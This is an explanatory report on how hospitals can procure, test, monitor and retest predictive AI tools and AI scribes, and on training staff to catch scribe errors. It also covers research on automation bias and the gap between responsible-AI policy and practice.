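American hospitals will soon lose a standard source of information about the predictive tools in their patient record software. Since January 2025, certified software that offers such a tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains. These include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will maintain it. In October 2026 the US health department issued a rule, HTI-5, that removes this requirement. The rule takes effect around the end of the year, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026)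 from ONC, the office that certifies the software.

The change should save developers money. Yesil (2026) objects in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* that hospitals will have to do the checking instead. Epic has promised to keep publishing its documentation, but smaller developers are not required to.

A hospital can still put the same questions in its tender. For a predictive tool it should ask:

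- How did you define the condition, and from what moment did you count it as having started?
- Which hospitals and patients did you test on, and how common was the condition there?
- At which threshold did you get these results, and how many alerts a day would that mean for a hospital of our size?
- How did the tool perform for different ages, sexes and ethnic groups, and how many cases did each group contain?
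- Has anyone tested it who does not work for you or receive money from you?
- Which version did you test, and is it the one we would get?

For a scribe, the hospital should also ask how the supplier counts errors, whether it checks for omissions, and which accents and languages it has tested. If the supplier will not say how it defined an error, the hospital cannot interpret its accuracy figure. Good answers help the hospital choose which products to test, but it still has to test them.

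### Testing a predictive model

The hospital can test a sepsis alert in three stages, each of which puts more at stake than the last.

1. Run the model on past patients, a method called retrospective testing. The test must use only the information that staff had at the time of each prediction, or the model will benefit from results that arrived later. Clinicians should agree on the definition of sepsis before anyone sees the scores.
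2. Run it silently. The model scores current patients, but the staff treating them do not see the scores. This can expose faults that old data hide, such as blood results that reach the model two hours late.
3. Use it on one or two wards. The hospital can now find out whether nurses respond to the alerts, how long each response takes and which cases the model misses.

When testing a sepsis model, the number of sepsis cases matters more than the number of patients. If the model catches 40 of 50 cases, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the true figure could be about 11 percentage points higher or lower. With 200 cases, the margin falls to about 6 points. In a hospital where 2% of patients develop sepsis, 200 cases means 10,000 admissions, so a small hospital may need several years of records.

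Accuracy is even harder to measure for small groups of patients. In the silent test near Boston, the model caught 62% of all sepsis cases but only 35% of those in the youngest adults. That group had 54 cases, so the true figure could be from about a quarter to a half. Among patients over 69, the model caught more cases but raised false alarms for about a third of those without sepsis. A hospital with many elderly patients would want to know this before turning on the alerts.

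The threshold should reflect how many alerts staff can handle. If the hospital in the 2% example admits 1,000 patients a month, it can expect 114 alerts. At 15 minutes each, nurses would spend about 28 hours a month on alerts to find 16 cases. That may be well worth the time for a disease that can kill within hours, but the ward manager should agree to it in advance.

Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for several hours to avoid overloading staff. Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that the model then ranked patients barely better than chance. An early false alarm could suppress a later warning about the same patient. A hospital should therefore test the alert with the silencing rule it plans to use.

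A hospital that replaces an alert can keep the old one running silently for comparison, as all four health systems in the 2026 study did. That study did not measure whether the new alert saved lives, but during limited use the hospital could at least record whether patients with sepsis get antibiotics sooner.

A bank can test a credit model in the same order, whether it built the model or bought it, and SR 26-2 covers both. But the bank must wait months or years to see who defaults, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

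### Testing a scribe

An AI scribe produces no score to compare with a later diagnosis, so reviewers have to compare its notes with what was said. They need the recording, because a note that leaves out an allergy can look complete.

The hospital should choose consultations at random from every clinic in the trial. If doctors choose them, they may pick the tidy ones. Two clinicians grade each note separately, and a third settles disagreements. The grades should reflect possible harm:

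| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Could lead to wrong or delayed treatment | The note omits a penicillin allergy or multiplies a dose by ten |
| Moderate | Could mislead a colleague but is unlikely to injure anyone | The note gives a cough's duration as two days instead of two weeks |
| Minor | Has no effect on care | The note repeats a sentence |

A single error rate without grades is of little use to the hospital, because it depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. The hospital should write out examples of each grade and have its reviewers practise on the same ten notes before they start.

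A hospital testing an AI scribe should grade both the scribe's drafts and the notes that doctors sign. Errors in the drafts show how good the product is, while those left in signed notes could reach the next doctor. Given the errors in current products, requiring every draft to be free of serious errors might rule out every scribe on the market. The hospital could reasonably apply that standard to signed notes and set a separate limit for errors in drafts, so that doctors don't spend all day correcting them.

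If reviewers check 300 signed notes and find no serious error, the hospital still cannot confidently rule out an error rate of 1%. At that rate, the chance of drawing 300 clean notes would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. By the rule of three, after n checks with no failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. In a hospital with 100,000 consultations a year, a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 notes with a serious error. To lower the limit to 0.1%, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 notes and find no serious error.

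The rule also assumes that reviewers spot every serious error. If they spot only half, the true rate could be as high as about 2% even if all 300 notes appear clean. The rule applies to each group of patients separately, so if only 30 of the 300 notes come from consultations with an interpreter, the limit for those patients is about 10%. The hospital should review extra notes from groups that the scribe might serve badly, such as patients with strong accents, speech difficulties or a relative who does most of the talking.

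The test is still useful. A product that puts serious errors into 5% of signed notes would almost certainly fail it, and one clinician could review all 300 notes in about 50 hours, at ten minutes each. The hospital should also grade some notes that doctors typed themselves, since those contain mistakes too. To find out whether the scribe saves doctors time, the hospital would need a separate trial.

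The hospital's risk rating for the scribe depends on whether doctors catch its mistakes. The hospital can measure this by planting errors in drafts about invented patients and asking doctors to correct them. If doctors catch 15 of 20 planted errors, and 2% of real drafts contain a serious error, about 0.5% of signed notes would still contain one. The real figure is probably higher, because doctors who know they are being tested will read more carefully than they do at the end of a clinic.

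AI may eventually do much of this reviewing. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes a contract from the US Food and Drug Administration to develop "juries" of language models that assess AI-written radiology reports, using a million examinations. For now, the hospital could let a model pick out suspicious notes for people to read. People should also read a random sample of the notes the model passed, to find what it missed.

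### What American hospitals report

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI report testing it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) used a federally funded survey from 2024 and found that, among hospitals with predictive AI, 82% had evaluated it for accuracy, 74% had evaluated it for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored it after deployment.

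These figures include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models. The share that had tested all or most of their models was 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias, and 58% had evaluated all or most of them after deployment. The lower figures in *Moving beyond the benchmarks* appear to come from the previous year's survey and to use a stricter count, which probably explains most of the gap.

A "yes" on the survey is weak evidence of good testing. The question was whether someone had evaluated the models with data from the hospital or its health system. A hospital could answer yes after testing a model on 50 patients or 50,000, or because a sister hospital had done the work. The answer does not show whether the model passed, or whether anyone would have switched it off if it had failed. Respondents were typically chief information officers, and 15% did not know the answer for accuracy,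 21% for bias and 18% for monitoring. Only 51% of hospitals responded. The survey covered predictive models, so it provides no evidence about scribes.

Hospitals with fewer resources test less. The percentages below appear to count hospitals that tested all or most of their models, so they are best compared with the 71%, 57% and 58% above.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | After deployment |
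|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |

Whether a hospital was independent or part of a larger system made a bigger difference to testing than its location did. This is plausible because a system can employ one team to test a model for all its hospitals. The choice of software supplier may also matter. Of the hospitals that used the leading supplier of patient-record software, 80% tested for accuracy, compared with 52% of the others. These simple comparisons do not prove that the supplier's software makes testing easier, partly because large systems may favour that supplier.

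### Drift, updates and withdrawal

A system that passes its test can still get worse after deployment. Drift is a change in performance caused by changes in the data, the users or the model. For example, a laboratory might start reporting a result in different units, or doctors might stop reading the scribe's drafts because the first hundred were fine.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020.

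The researchers did not measure accuracy, and the patients who remained in hospital were sicker, so many of the extra alerts may have been right. Staff still had to answer them during an emergency. The count was also easy to collect. Across the 24 hospitals, the share had stayed at 9% or 10% for eight weeks before the first case, then rose to 11% and 15%. A rule requiring a review at 12% would have triggered one about a week before Michigan acted.

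Accuracy is hard to monitor because the system changes what staff do. A good sepsis alert may lead a doctor to treat an infection before it becomes sepsis, which makes the alert look false. An alert can also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which count towards the usual definition of sepsis and so make the alert look right. A hospital should therefore have a clinician read a small sample of cases, including patients who developed sepsis with no alert.

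The thresholds need to be in writing before launch, when nobody has a failing product to defend. The hospital might choose these:

| Measure | Review if | Suspend if |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert: share of patients with an alert each day | It reaches 12%, when 9% is normal | Nurses can no longer respond in time |
| Sepsis alert: share of sepsis cases it missed | It reaches 30% in a quarter, when 20% is normal | It reaches 40% |
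| Scribe: serious errors in 50 random signed notes a month | There is one | There are three, or one error injures a patient |
| Scribe: how much of each draft doctors change | It rises or falls by a third | The review finds that doctors are not reading drafts |
| Either: version number | The supplier announces a change | It changes without notice |

These numbers are illustrative, but the hospital can check its own with the same calculation. If 1% of signed notes contain a serious error, a monthly sample of 50 will include three or more by chance about once in six years. If the rate rises to 5%, that will happen in nearly half of all months. The rule therefore causes few false alarms and would probably catch a large deterioration within two months, but it would be slow to catch a rise from 1% to 2%.

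A fall in the number of corrections doctors make needs as much attention as a rise. The scribe may have improved, or tired doctors may have stopped checking its notes. To find out which, the hospital has to grade a sample of signed notes.

A supplier's update can change a product's performance overnight. The contract should require notice of each update, a version number and, where possible, a way to return to the old version. If the hospital compared products using 15 scripted consultations, as McLeod Health did, it can record staff acting them out, play the recordings to each new version and compare the notes, which takes an afternoon. It should play each recording three times, because a scribe's output varies between runs. The resulting 45 notes would show if a new version had started adding examinations that never took place. But even if none of the notes contained a serious error, the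 true rate of serious errors could still be nearly 7%, so this quick check doesn't replace a full test.

A hospital whose supplier will not disclose version numbers could play its recordings every month to look for unannounced changes.

A hospital that suspends a system should state what would allow it back into use, such as a corrected version passing the original test. It should withdraw the system permanently if the supplier cannot explain a serious fault, if the same fault returns after a fix, or if the system's benefits no longer justify the work of checking it.

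### Why test results expire

AI is improving so fast that a test result can describe a product that is no longer sold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time for task length as four months. At that rate, task length grows eightfold in a year, a common interval between reviews of a hospital product.

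The tasks are mostly in software, so an eightfold gain does not mean that models make an eighth as many errors in medical notes. Progress has also been uneven. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Those were evaluations for AI researchers, but the result is a reason for clinicians to design the hospital's test themselves, even if a model helps to run it.

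Fast progress in AI can make a test out of date in several ways. The supplier may replace the model underneath an AI scribe, so the old error rate no longer applies. The test may also become too easy, so that every product gets full marks on 15 scripts that once separated good products from bad ones. METR had to add much longer and more open-ended tasks for a similar reason. New abilities also lead to new uses. For example, a scribe that passed its test for taking notes may gain a button that suggests diagnoses, which nobody has tested.

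A decision to reject a product can also become outdated. If a hospital turned down an AI scribe in 2024 because it could not follow two people talking at once, the product may now do this well. Epic's second sepsis model, for example, deserved a second look.

The hospital should retest when:

- the supplier changes the model, or cannot say whether it has;
- the hospital gives the system a new purpose, more access or more freedom to act;
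- a new clinic, language or group of patients starts to use it;
- the hospital changes its laboratory, record system or way of working;
- monitoring crosses a review threshold;
- another hospital reports a serious fault in the same product;
- a year has passed since the last full test.

The size of the retest should match the size of the change. Replaying the recordings is enough for a minor update. A new underlying model calls for a fresh sample of real notes. If the scribe gains the power to send referrals, the hospital should treat it as a new system and repeat all the tests, including the security checks.

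Frequent retesting costs money, and a hospital that tries to test every monthly release in full will soon give up. It could ask the supplier to bundle changes into two or three releases a year. This would delay some improvements, so the contract should exempt urgent security fixes.

### Testing with other hospitals

A small independent hospital may have no one who can run these tests. The large gap between independent hospitals and those that belong to systems suggests that sharing the work could help. Ten hospitals using the same scribe could each review 300 signed notes by the same rules. If none of the 3,000 notes contained a serious error, the upper limit on the pooled rate of serious errors would be 0.1%, which no small hospital could show alone. With only 300 notes, the limit would be 1%. Together, the hospitals might also have enough consultations held through interpreters to draw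 useful conclusions about those patients.

To pool their results, the hospitals would need to use the same version of the system in similar ways. Pooled results can also hide a problem at one hospital, such as a bad microphone or careless doctors, so each hospital should see its own results next to the group's. The hospitals could share grades and counts without sharing recordings. The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study similarly ran the same analysis separately and pooled only the results.

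A regional health authority, a university or a large neighbouring hospital could run such a service. It could question suppliers, maintain the test recordings, train reviewers and repeat the tests after updates. Suppliers would benefit from answering one set of questions instead of fifty. But a service that depends on suppliers' fees has a reason to pass their products, so the hospitals should pay for it or at least choose its leaders. It should publish which products fail as well as which pass. If the shared test misses a fault, every member could miss it too.

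ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, now accepts reports of AI errors through its reporting network (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A hospital can learn from these reports about a fault that its own sample was too small to reveal. The reports cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors go unreported or how many notes the product wrote.

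The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has introduced an AI certification intended for small rural clinics as well as large systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). This could help a clinic organise its work, but certifying a clinic's procedures does not test the AI scribe it bought.

Each hospital still has some work to do, even with the best shared service. The sepsis study's thresholds of 14 and 37 came from the same model, so a group can recommend a method for choosing a threshold but not the number. A small hospital could rely on the group for the main accuracy test, run the alert silently for a few months to set its own threshold, and then try it on one ward. To test the scribe, it could check 50 of its own notes. If none had serious errors, the true rate of such errors could still be about 6%, but the check would have a fair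 chance of revealing a local fault, such as a broken microphone in the hospital's busiest clinic.

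## Training staff and leaders

Even an AI scribe that passes its tests will get some notes wrong, and the hospital relies on its doctors to notice. Training is meant to make them better at this, and EU law requires organisations to support it, but there is little evidence about whether training changes what people do when the AI makes a mistake. The hospital should therefore test what its staff can do after a course instead of only recording that they attended.

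### What each person needs to know

AI literacy means knowing enough about a system's abilities, limits and risks to use or oversee it competently, and how much is enough depends on the job. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), from the European think tank Interface, groups people by how they deal with AI, whatever their seniority. Everyone in an organisation learns which systems it uses, what can go wrong and whom to tell. People who use a system in their work also learn how it fails and how to check its output. Those who oversee a high-risk system must be able to recognise a malfunction and know when to override it.

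Interface puts buyers of high-risk tools in the most demanding group, which makes sense because a buyer's mistake affects every user. Board members have no group of their own, although they may approve a tool that they will never use. The hospital could divide the work like this:

| Role | What they need to know | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Board member | Which AI uses could injure patients, how good the evidence for them is, and what would justify stopping one | Present a proposal that relies entirely on the supplier's accuracy figures, and see whether anyone asks for a local test |
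| Buyer | What the product is for, what the supplier may do with data, and which version the hospital will get | Put a clause that allows training on de-identified recordings into a sample contract, and ask the buyer to mark the problems |
| Frontline user | What the tool gets wrong, how to check a draft, when to switch it off and how to report a fault | Plant errors in draft notes |
| Technical reviewer | How prevalence, thresholds and drift affect results, and what the system can access | Supply a sepsis alert's sensitivity and specificity and the hospital's own sepsis rate, and ask what share of alerts will be right |

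These exercises take more effort than a quiz, but the hospital cannot easily buy a suitable test. Interface cites a 2024 review that found the validated AI literacy scales were built for students and the general public. Free general courses, such as Finland's Elements of AI, can cover the basics so that the hospital's sessions can focus on its own tools.

Banks and government bodies can adapt the same exercises. A bank might put the wrong income into an AI summary of a loan application and see whether the underwriter checks it against the payslips. A benefits agency might show its officers a list of people flagged by a fraud model and ask how many are probably innocent.

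### What the law requires

Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI for them. The European Commission later proposed abolishing this duty and having governments encourage AI literacy instead. The European Parliament insisted on keeping a softer version, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. Since 27 July 2026, organisations have had to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but the article now makes clear that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual.

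The duty covers the scribe even though the scribe is probably not high-risk. It also covers agency doctors and contractors who use AI on the hospital's behalf. The hospital must take account of what these people already know, where they will use the system and which patients it will affect. According to *AI literacy*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the hospital does not need a certificate, a standard course or an AI officer. But the regulator recommends recording each course's content, length and participants, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

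A hospital could probably satisfy the amended Article 4 with a course that teaches very little, so compliance is weak evidence of competence. Article 26 separately imposes a stricter duty, which is to have competent overseers for high-risk systems. Article 4 still applies when a doctor checks every note. According to the Commission's 2025 guidance, summarised in Data Protection Report's *AI literacy the Commission's pointers on building your programme* (2025), literacy is more important for people who do such checks, because they cannot oversee a system they do not understand.

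Other frameworks include similar provisions. The NIST AI RMF does not use the term "AI literacy", but it recommends that organisations give staff risk training relevant to their duties. ISO/IEC 42001 emphasises competence, documentation and continual improvement. US federal agencies must train the people who operate high-impact AI. One well-designed course, with good records, could serve as evidence for all of these.

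### How large the knowledge gap is

In the survey where 72.3% of respondents named decision-makers' lack of knowledge as a barrier in the health system, 62.8% named it as a barrier in their own institutions, still the highest figure for any barrier. Although 76.4% of respondents were excited about AI in health care, only 20.3% felt well informed about it. Some 16.9% said their institution funded AI activities.

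*Healthcare professionals show high AI enthusiasm but limited knowledge* is reasonable evidence that staff feel underinformed, but weak evidence about what leaders know. The researchers recruited partly through professional networks and social media, which probably attracted people already interested in AI. They analysed 148 complete responses, 77.7% from Germany, collected between September 2024 and January 2025, before many hospitals had AI scribes. They did not test leaders' knowledge, and a doctor whose proposal the board rejected might well blame the board's ignorance when the real reason was cost.

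Respondents at institutions that already used AI rated their own knowledge higher. Using AI may teach people about it, or better-informed hospitals may adopt it sooner. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Training in AI has also lagged behind its use. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 1,005 British general practitioners. One in four used generative AI at work, and 95% of those users reported no professional training in it.

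### Whether training changes behaviour

For a doctor, appropriate reliance on AI means accepting its correct advice and rejecting its wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) separates these behaviours from stated trust, because we can't tell from a person's opinion of a system what they did when it was wrong. A course may therefore leave doctors feeling confident but teach them nothing useful, or make them less careful.

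Courses can raise scores on AI literacy questionnaires. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who did a role-playing exercise about how language models learn scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, compared with 51.4 in a control group. The largest difference was in data literacy. Their scores for recognising AI persuasion and its influence were not significantly higher, and the scores that did improve are not evidence that a doctor would spot a wrong dose.

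A trial in Pakistan was closer to the hospital's problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* studied 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given unaltered recommendations.

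The group with flawed advice also chose the right main diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5% for the other group. But the 76.1% includes three cases in which the advice was sound. If the physicians did as well on those as the other group, they were right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice.

Twenty hours is far more training than most hospitals could give, and it did not prevent the problem. But every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial could not show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of 60 physicians, has the same limitation. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to give the same flawed advice to trained and untrained physicians.

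An AI's explanations can make people more willing to accept its mistakes, so they may be a poor substitute for training. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, participants who saw AI suggestions did worse when the AI was wrong than participants without AI help. Adding written reasoning to the suggestions increased over-reliance further.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of presenting advice that was correct 75% of the time. With one version, participants accepted 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they accepted 77.4% of the correct advice but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice. They accepted more advice of both kinds with the second version, but were no better at telling which advice was correct. Their decisions were appropriate in about 62% of trials with the first version and 67% with the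 second, whereas accepting all the advice would have been appropriate in 75%. A hospital therefore should not measure good judgement by how often doctors disagree with the AI.

Expertise in the subject seems to help more reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that the least experienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among the very experienced, it still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. In a simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found much less automation bias (undue deference to a computer's advice) among those at the higher level of medical training.

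These experiments concern diagnosis, which is a different task from checking a note. A doctor who has just spoken to the patient knows what the note should contain, which ought to make errors easier to find. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the false entry, and the least experienced one left it in. This is encouraging, but it was only one error. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) reports that no study has measured whether trainee doctors catch errors in the notes that scribes write for them.

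### What a reviewer needs

*For the record*, a review of voice tools, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a hospital cannot assume a similar improvement unless its doctors have the time and skill to review drafts and know what errors to expect.

*For the record* also describes a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, a doctor who saw 20 patients in a day would spend 90 minutes editing. Managers as well as doctors need to understand this, because if the hospital fills the time the scribe saves with extra appointments, doctors lose the time they need to check the drafts.

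Finding omissions takes particular skill, because the doctor has to compare the draft with what happened. The comparison is much easier before the next patient comes in than at the end of the day.

Serious errors are also uncommon enough for doctors to stop expecting them. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 physicians at UC Davis Health in California to assess some of the notes AI had drafted for them. Of 356 drafts, 5.3%, or about one in 19, contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. In a separate set of 960 notes, physicians had left 14.9% unedited. Many of those probably needed no changes, since 68% of the assessed drafts raised no concerns. But the physicians were volunteers judging notes from their own consultations, and they may have missed errors in the assessment too.

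A record of the system's past errors can counter this false sense of security. In the Romanian hospital that Stoiacovici and colleagues surveyed, staff who had come across a clinically relevant AI error said they checked 74% of AI documents line by line, compared with 64% among those who had not. This does not prove that seeing errors makes people careful, because careful people may find more errors. Still, the hospital could send its doctors a monthly list of real mistakes from their own clinics, with patients' details removed, at very little cost.

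### Tools that staff already use

Stoiacovici and colleagues received usable answers from 126 of the 315 doctors, nurses and public health specialists they invited in early 2026. Of these, 44.4% used generative AI for clinical documents at least once a week. Most regular users used ChatGPT, and 64% had seen an error that could have affected a patient. Only about one in five respondents knew of any hospital guidance on generative AI.

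The survey covered one hospital and relied on self-reports. It also did not establish how many people were breaking a rule, because a hospital with no clear policy has not forbidden anything. But the figures are high enough for any hospital to assume that some of its staff do the same.

A ban alone may fail because the tools are useful and easy to reach. The regular users estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day, and the hospital cannot block a website on a doctor's own phone. Warnings about accuracy may not deter people either, since about three-quarters of both users and non-users worried about factual errors. The two groups differed far more on confidentiality, which worried 30% of users and 66% of non-users. Training should therefore explain what happens to a patient's details after someone types them into a public chatbot, and state which data staff may never enter.

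Offering an approved tool gives staff less reason to use unapproved ones, though there is little direct evidence on how well this works. An ambient scribe may not replace the tools staff already use. Among the Romanian users, 70% drafted discharge summaries with AI and 63% translated documents, whereas a scribe only writes up consultations. The hospital could ask staff which tasks they use chatbots for, then approve a general assistant under an enterprise contract if the scribe does not cover them. It could also compare visits to public chatbots on its network before and after the change. An anonymous survey could help capture use over mobile data, which the network comparison would miss.

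### A training plan for the scribe

Suppose 24 doctors in the hospital's two pilot clinics are going to use the scribe. Their training could be short:

1. **Before first use, 30 minutes.** Explain how the scribe produces a note, how to tell patients about it, when to switch it off and how to report a fault. Show real errors from the hospital's own tests.
2. **Practice, 45 minutes.** Give the doctors drafts with one known type of error, then drafts with several types. Raka and colleagues recommend increasing the difficulty in this way.
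3. **Planted-error test, 75 minutes.** Each doctor watches ten three-minute videos of acted consultations and corrects the scribe's draft after each one.
4. **First month of use.** Review a few of each doctor's signed notes and discuss any missed errors privately.
5. **Every three months, and after a major update.** Repeat a shorter test with new errors. Have doctors write an occasional note without the scribe, so that they can still work when it fails or a patient refuses it.

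The planted errors should resemble those that scribes really make. The examples below draw on errors that Taylor and colleagues and Fox and colleagues found, adapted for the test:

| Type of error | What happens in the video | What the draft contains |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The doctor discusses a CT scan | No mention of the scan |
| Wrong person | The patient mentions a spouse's anxiety medicine | The medicine in the patient's own list |
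| Reversed instruction | The doctor says to raise the dose if symptoms get worse | "Increase dose if symptoms improve" |
| Retracted treatment | The doctor suggests ibuprofen, then withdraws it on hearing about an ulcer | Ibuprofen as a current treatment |
| Invented finding | A telephone consultation about a rash | A physical examination |

Each doctor should get five drafts with one serious error each and five with none, in random order. The correct drafts show whether a doctor has started to change things that were right. The hospital should use invented patients and a separate copy of the record system, as in its other tests.

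For each doctor, the hospital should record the errors caught, the correct statements wrongly changed and the time taken. It should also ask doctors how many errors they think they caught. A doctor who says five but caught two learns that they overestimate their own checking. The executive who will sign off on going ahead could also watch a few of the videos and try the test, to see how easy it is to miss a mistake in a fluent note.

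The hospital can also test whether its course works. It could choose 12 of the 24 doctors at random to take the course first, test all 24, and then train the other 12 before they use the scribe. Each group would face 60 planted errors. If the trained doctors caught 48 and the others caught 36, the difference would be 20 percentage points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 36 points. The uncertainty is somewhat greater than this range suggests, because each doctor accounts for five of the errors. A test this small would detect a large benefit but could easily miss a modest one, unless several hospitals pooled their results.

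Five errors are too few to judge an individual doctor precisely. A doctor who catches 80% of errors in the long run would catch all five only about a third of the time. The hospital should use individual scores to decide who needs more practice, and should retest anyone who misses an allergy or a dangerous dose.

The test measures whether doctors can find errors when they are looking for them, so the hospital still needs its regular checks of signed notes. If trained doctors still miss many serious errors, the hospital should do more than repeat the course. It could make doctors confirm every drug and allergy on a separate screen, give them more time between patients, or choose a scribe that makes fewer mistakes.

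## Turning written policy into decisions

A doctor who spots a mistake in an AI scribe's note can correct it, but usually can't redesign the screen, lengthen appointments or switch the product off. Someone with the authority to make those changes has to hear about the problem first. Many organisations have a written AI policy but don't connect the staff who notice problems with the people who can act on them. This is one form of the principle-practice gap, the difference between an organisation's stated AI principles and what its staff and systems do.

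Researchers have described the gap between written policy and actual decisions in many kinds of organisation. For example, *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (Cools, 2025) draws on 22 expert interviews to describe a gap in transparency and explainability at the BBC. Researchers disagree about the cause, and each explanation suggests a different remedy. A hospital with vague principles should rewrite them, but rewriting will achieve little if the problem is that the clinical safety officer has no power to stop a product.

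### What 161 studies found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025 of people who work on AI in companies. The studies concern "responsible AI", which covers aims such as fairness, transparency, privacy and safety.

Much has improved since the earlier studies, in which many developers had never thought of fairness as relevant to their work, and testing for it often depended on one keen employee or followed a public scandal. Studies since 2023 describe specialist jobs, routine fairness tests and formal internal policies. Some companies include good documentation in staff performance targets. Most of this evidence comes from different people in different years, but one researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought AI ethics had become a more important issue.

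Other problems have persisted. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development, and more than 120 found that even staff assigned to responsible AI often lack the expertise for it. Over 100 describe guidance and tools that are too abstract for daily use. Some practitioners ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to argue that their model was fair.

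The review is good evidence of what practitioners believe is holding them back, but weak evidence of what would help. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. Practitioners also have an obvious reason to say their work needs more money. Most of the studies concerned predictive AI, and only nine included participants from Asia. All nine reviewers had written studies of the kind they were reviewing, and five work at Microsoft Research. The findings may also apply less to hospitals, which mostly buy AI, because the studies are mostly about building it.

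### Competing explanations

Specific requirements often fail to close most of the gap between written policy and practice, which suggests that vague principles, the most familiar explanation, are not the main cause. Deng and colleagues describe studies in finance, recruitment and health care where organisations had made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to do it. Vagueness does contribute. The review *Challenges of Responsible AI in Practice* lists abstract guidelines among five reasons why responsible AI guidelines have had little effect. If a policy promises only that the scribe will be "fair", for example, staff still don't know how many interpreted consultations to check.

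A shortage of tools is a less convincing explanation for the gap. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, listed an overabundance of tools as a possible cause. Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, note that the gap has persisted despite many toolkits, guidelines and frameworks. Suitable tools may still be scarce, since only 19 of the 161 studies proposed a tool designed for a particular application, field or stage of development. But Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, argues that the barriers are systemic and that existing technical approaches are too narrow to remove them.

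Much more evidence supports weak incentives as an explanation. An employee who delays a launch to run more tests visibly holds up colleagues, while the benefit may be an accident that never happens. In many of the studies, managers resisted practitioners' efforts when responsible AI would take money or time. Practitioners had more success when they could point to a law or to a customer who was asking for it.

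People who share a goal can still disagree about what it requires, so incentives cannot explain everything. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people involved with AI systems for combating human trafficking. Two of them were trying to help victims but had different views on handling data. One worked on a chatbot for people who might be victims and wanted to keep as little information about them as possible. The other, an investigator, wanted to combine as much data as possible and called protecting data at all costs "kind of a hindrance to the cause".

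Written policy may also fail to shape decisions because no one has the authority to apply it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI* reports that few companies with published AI principles say who is responsible for applying them in daily work, and even fewer say how.

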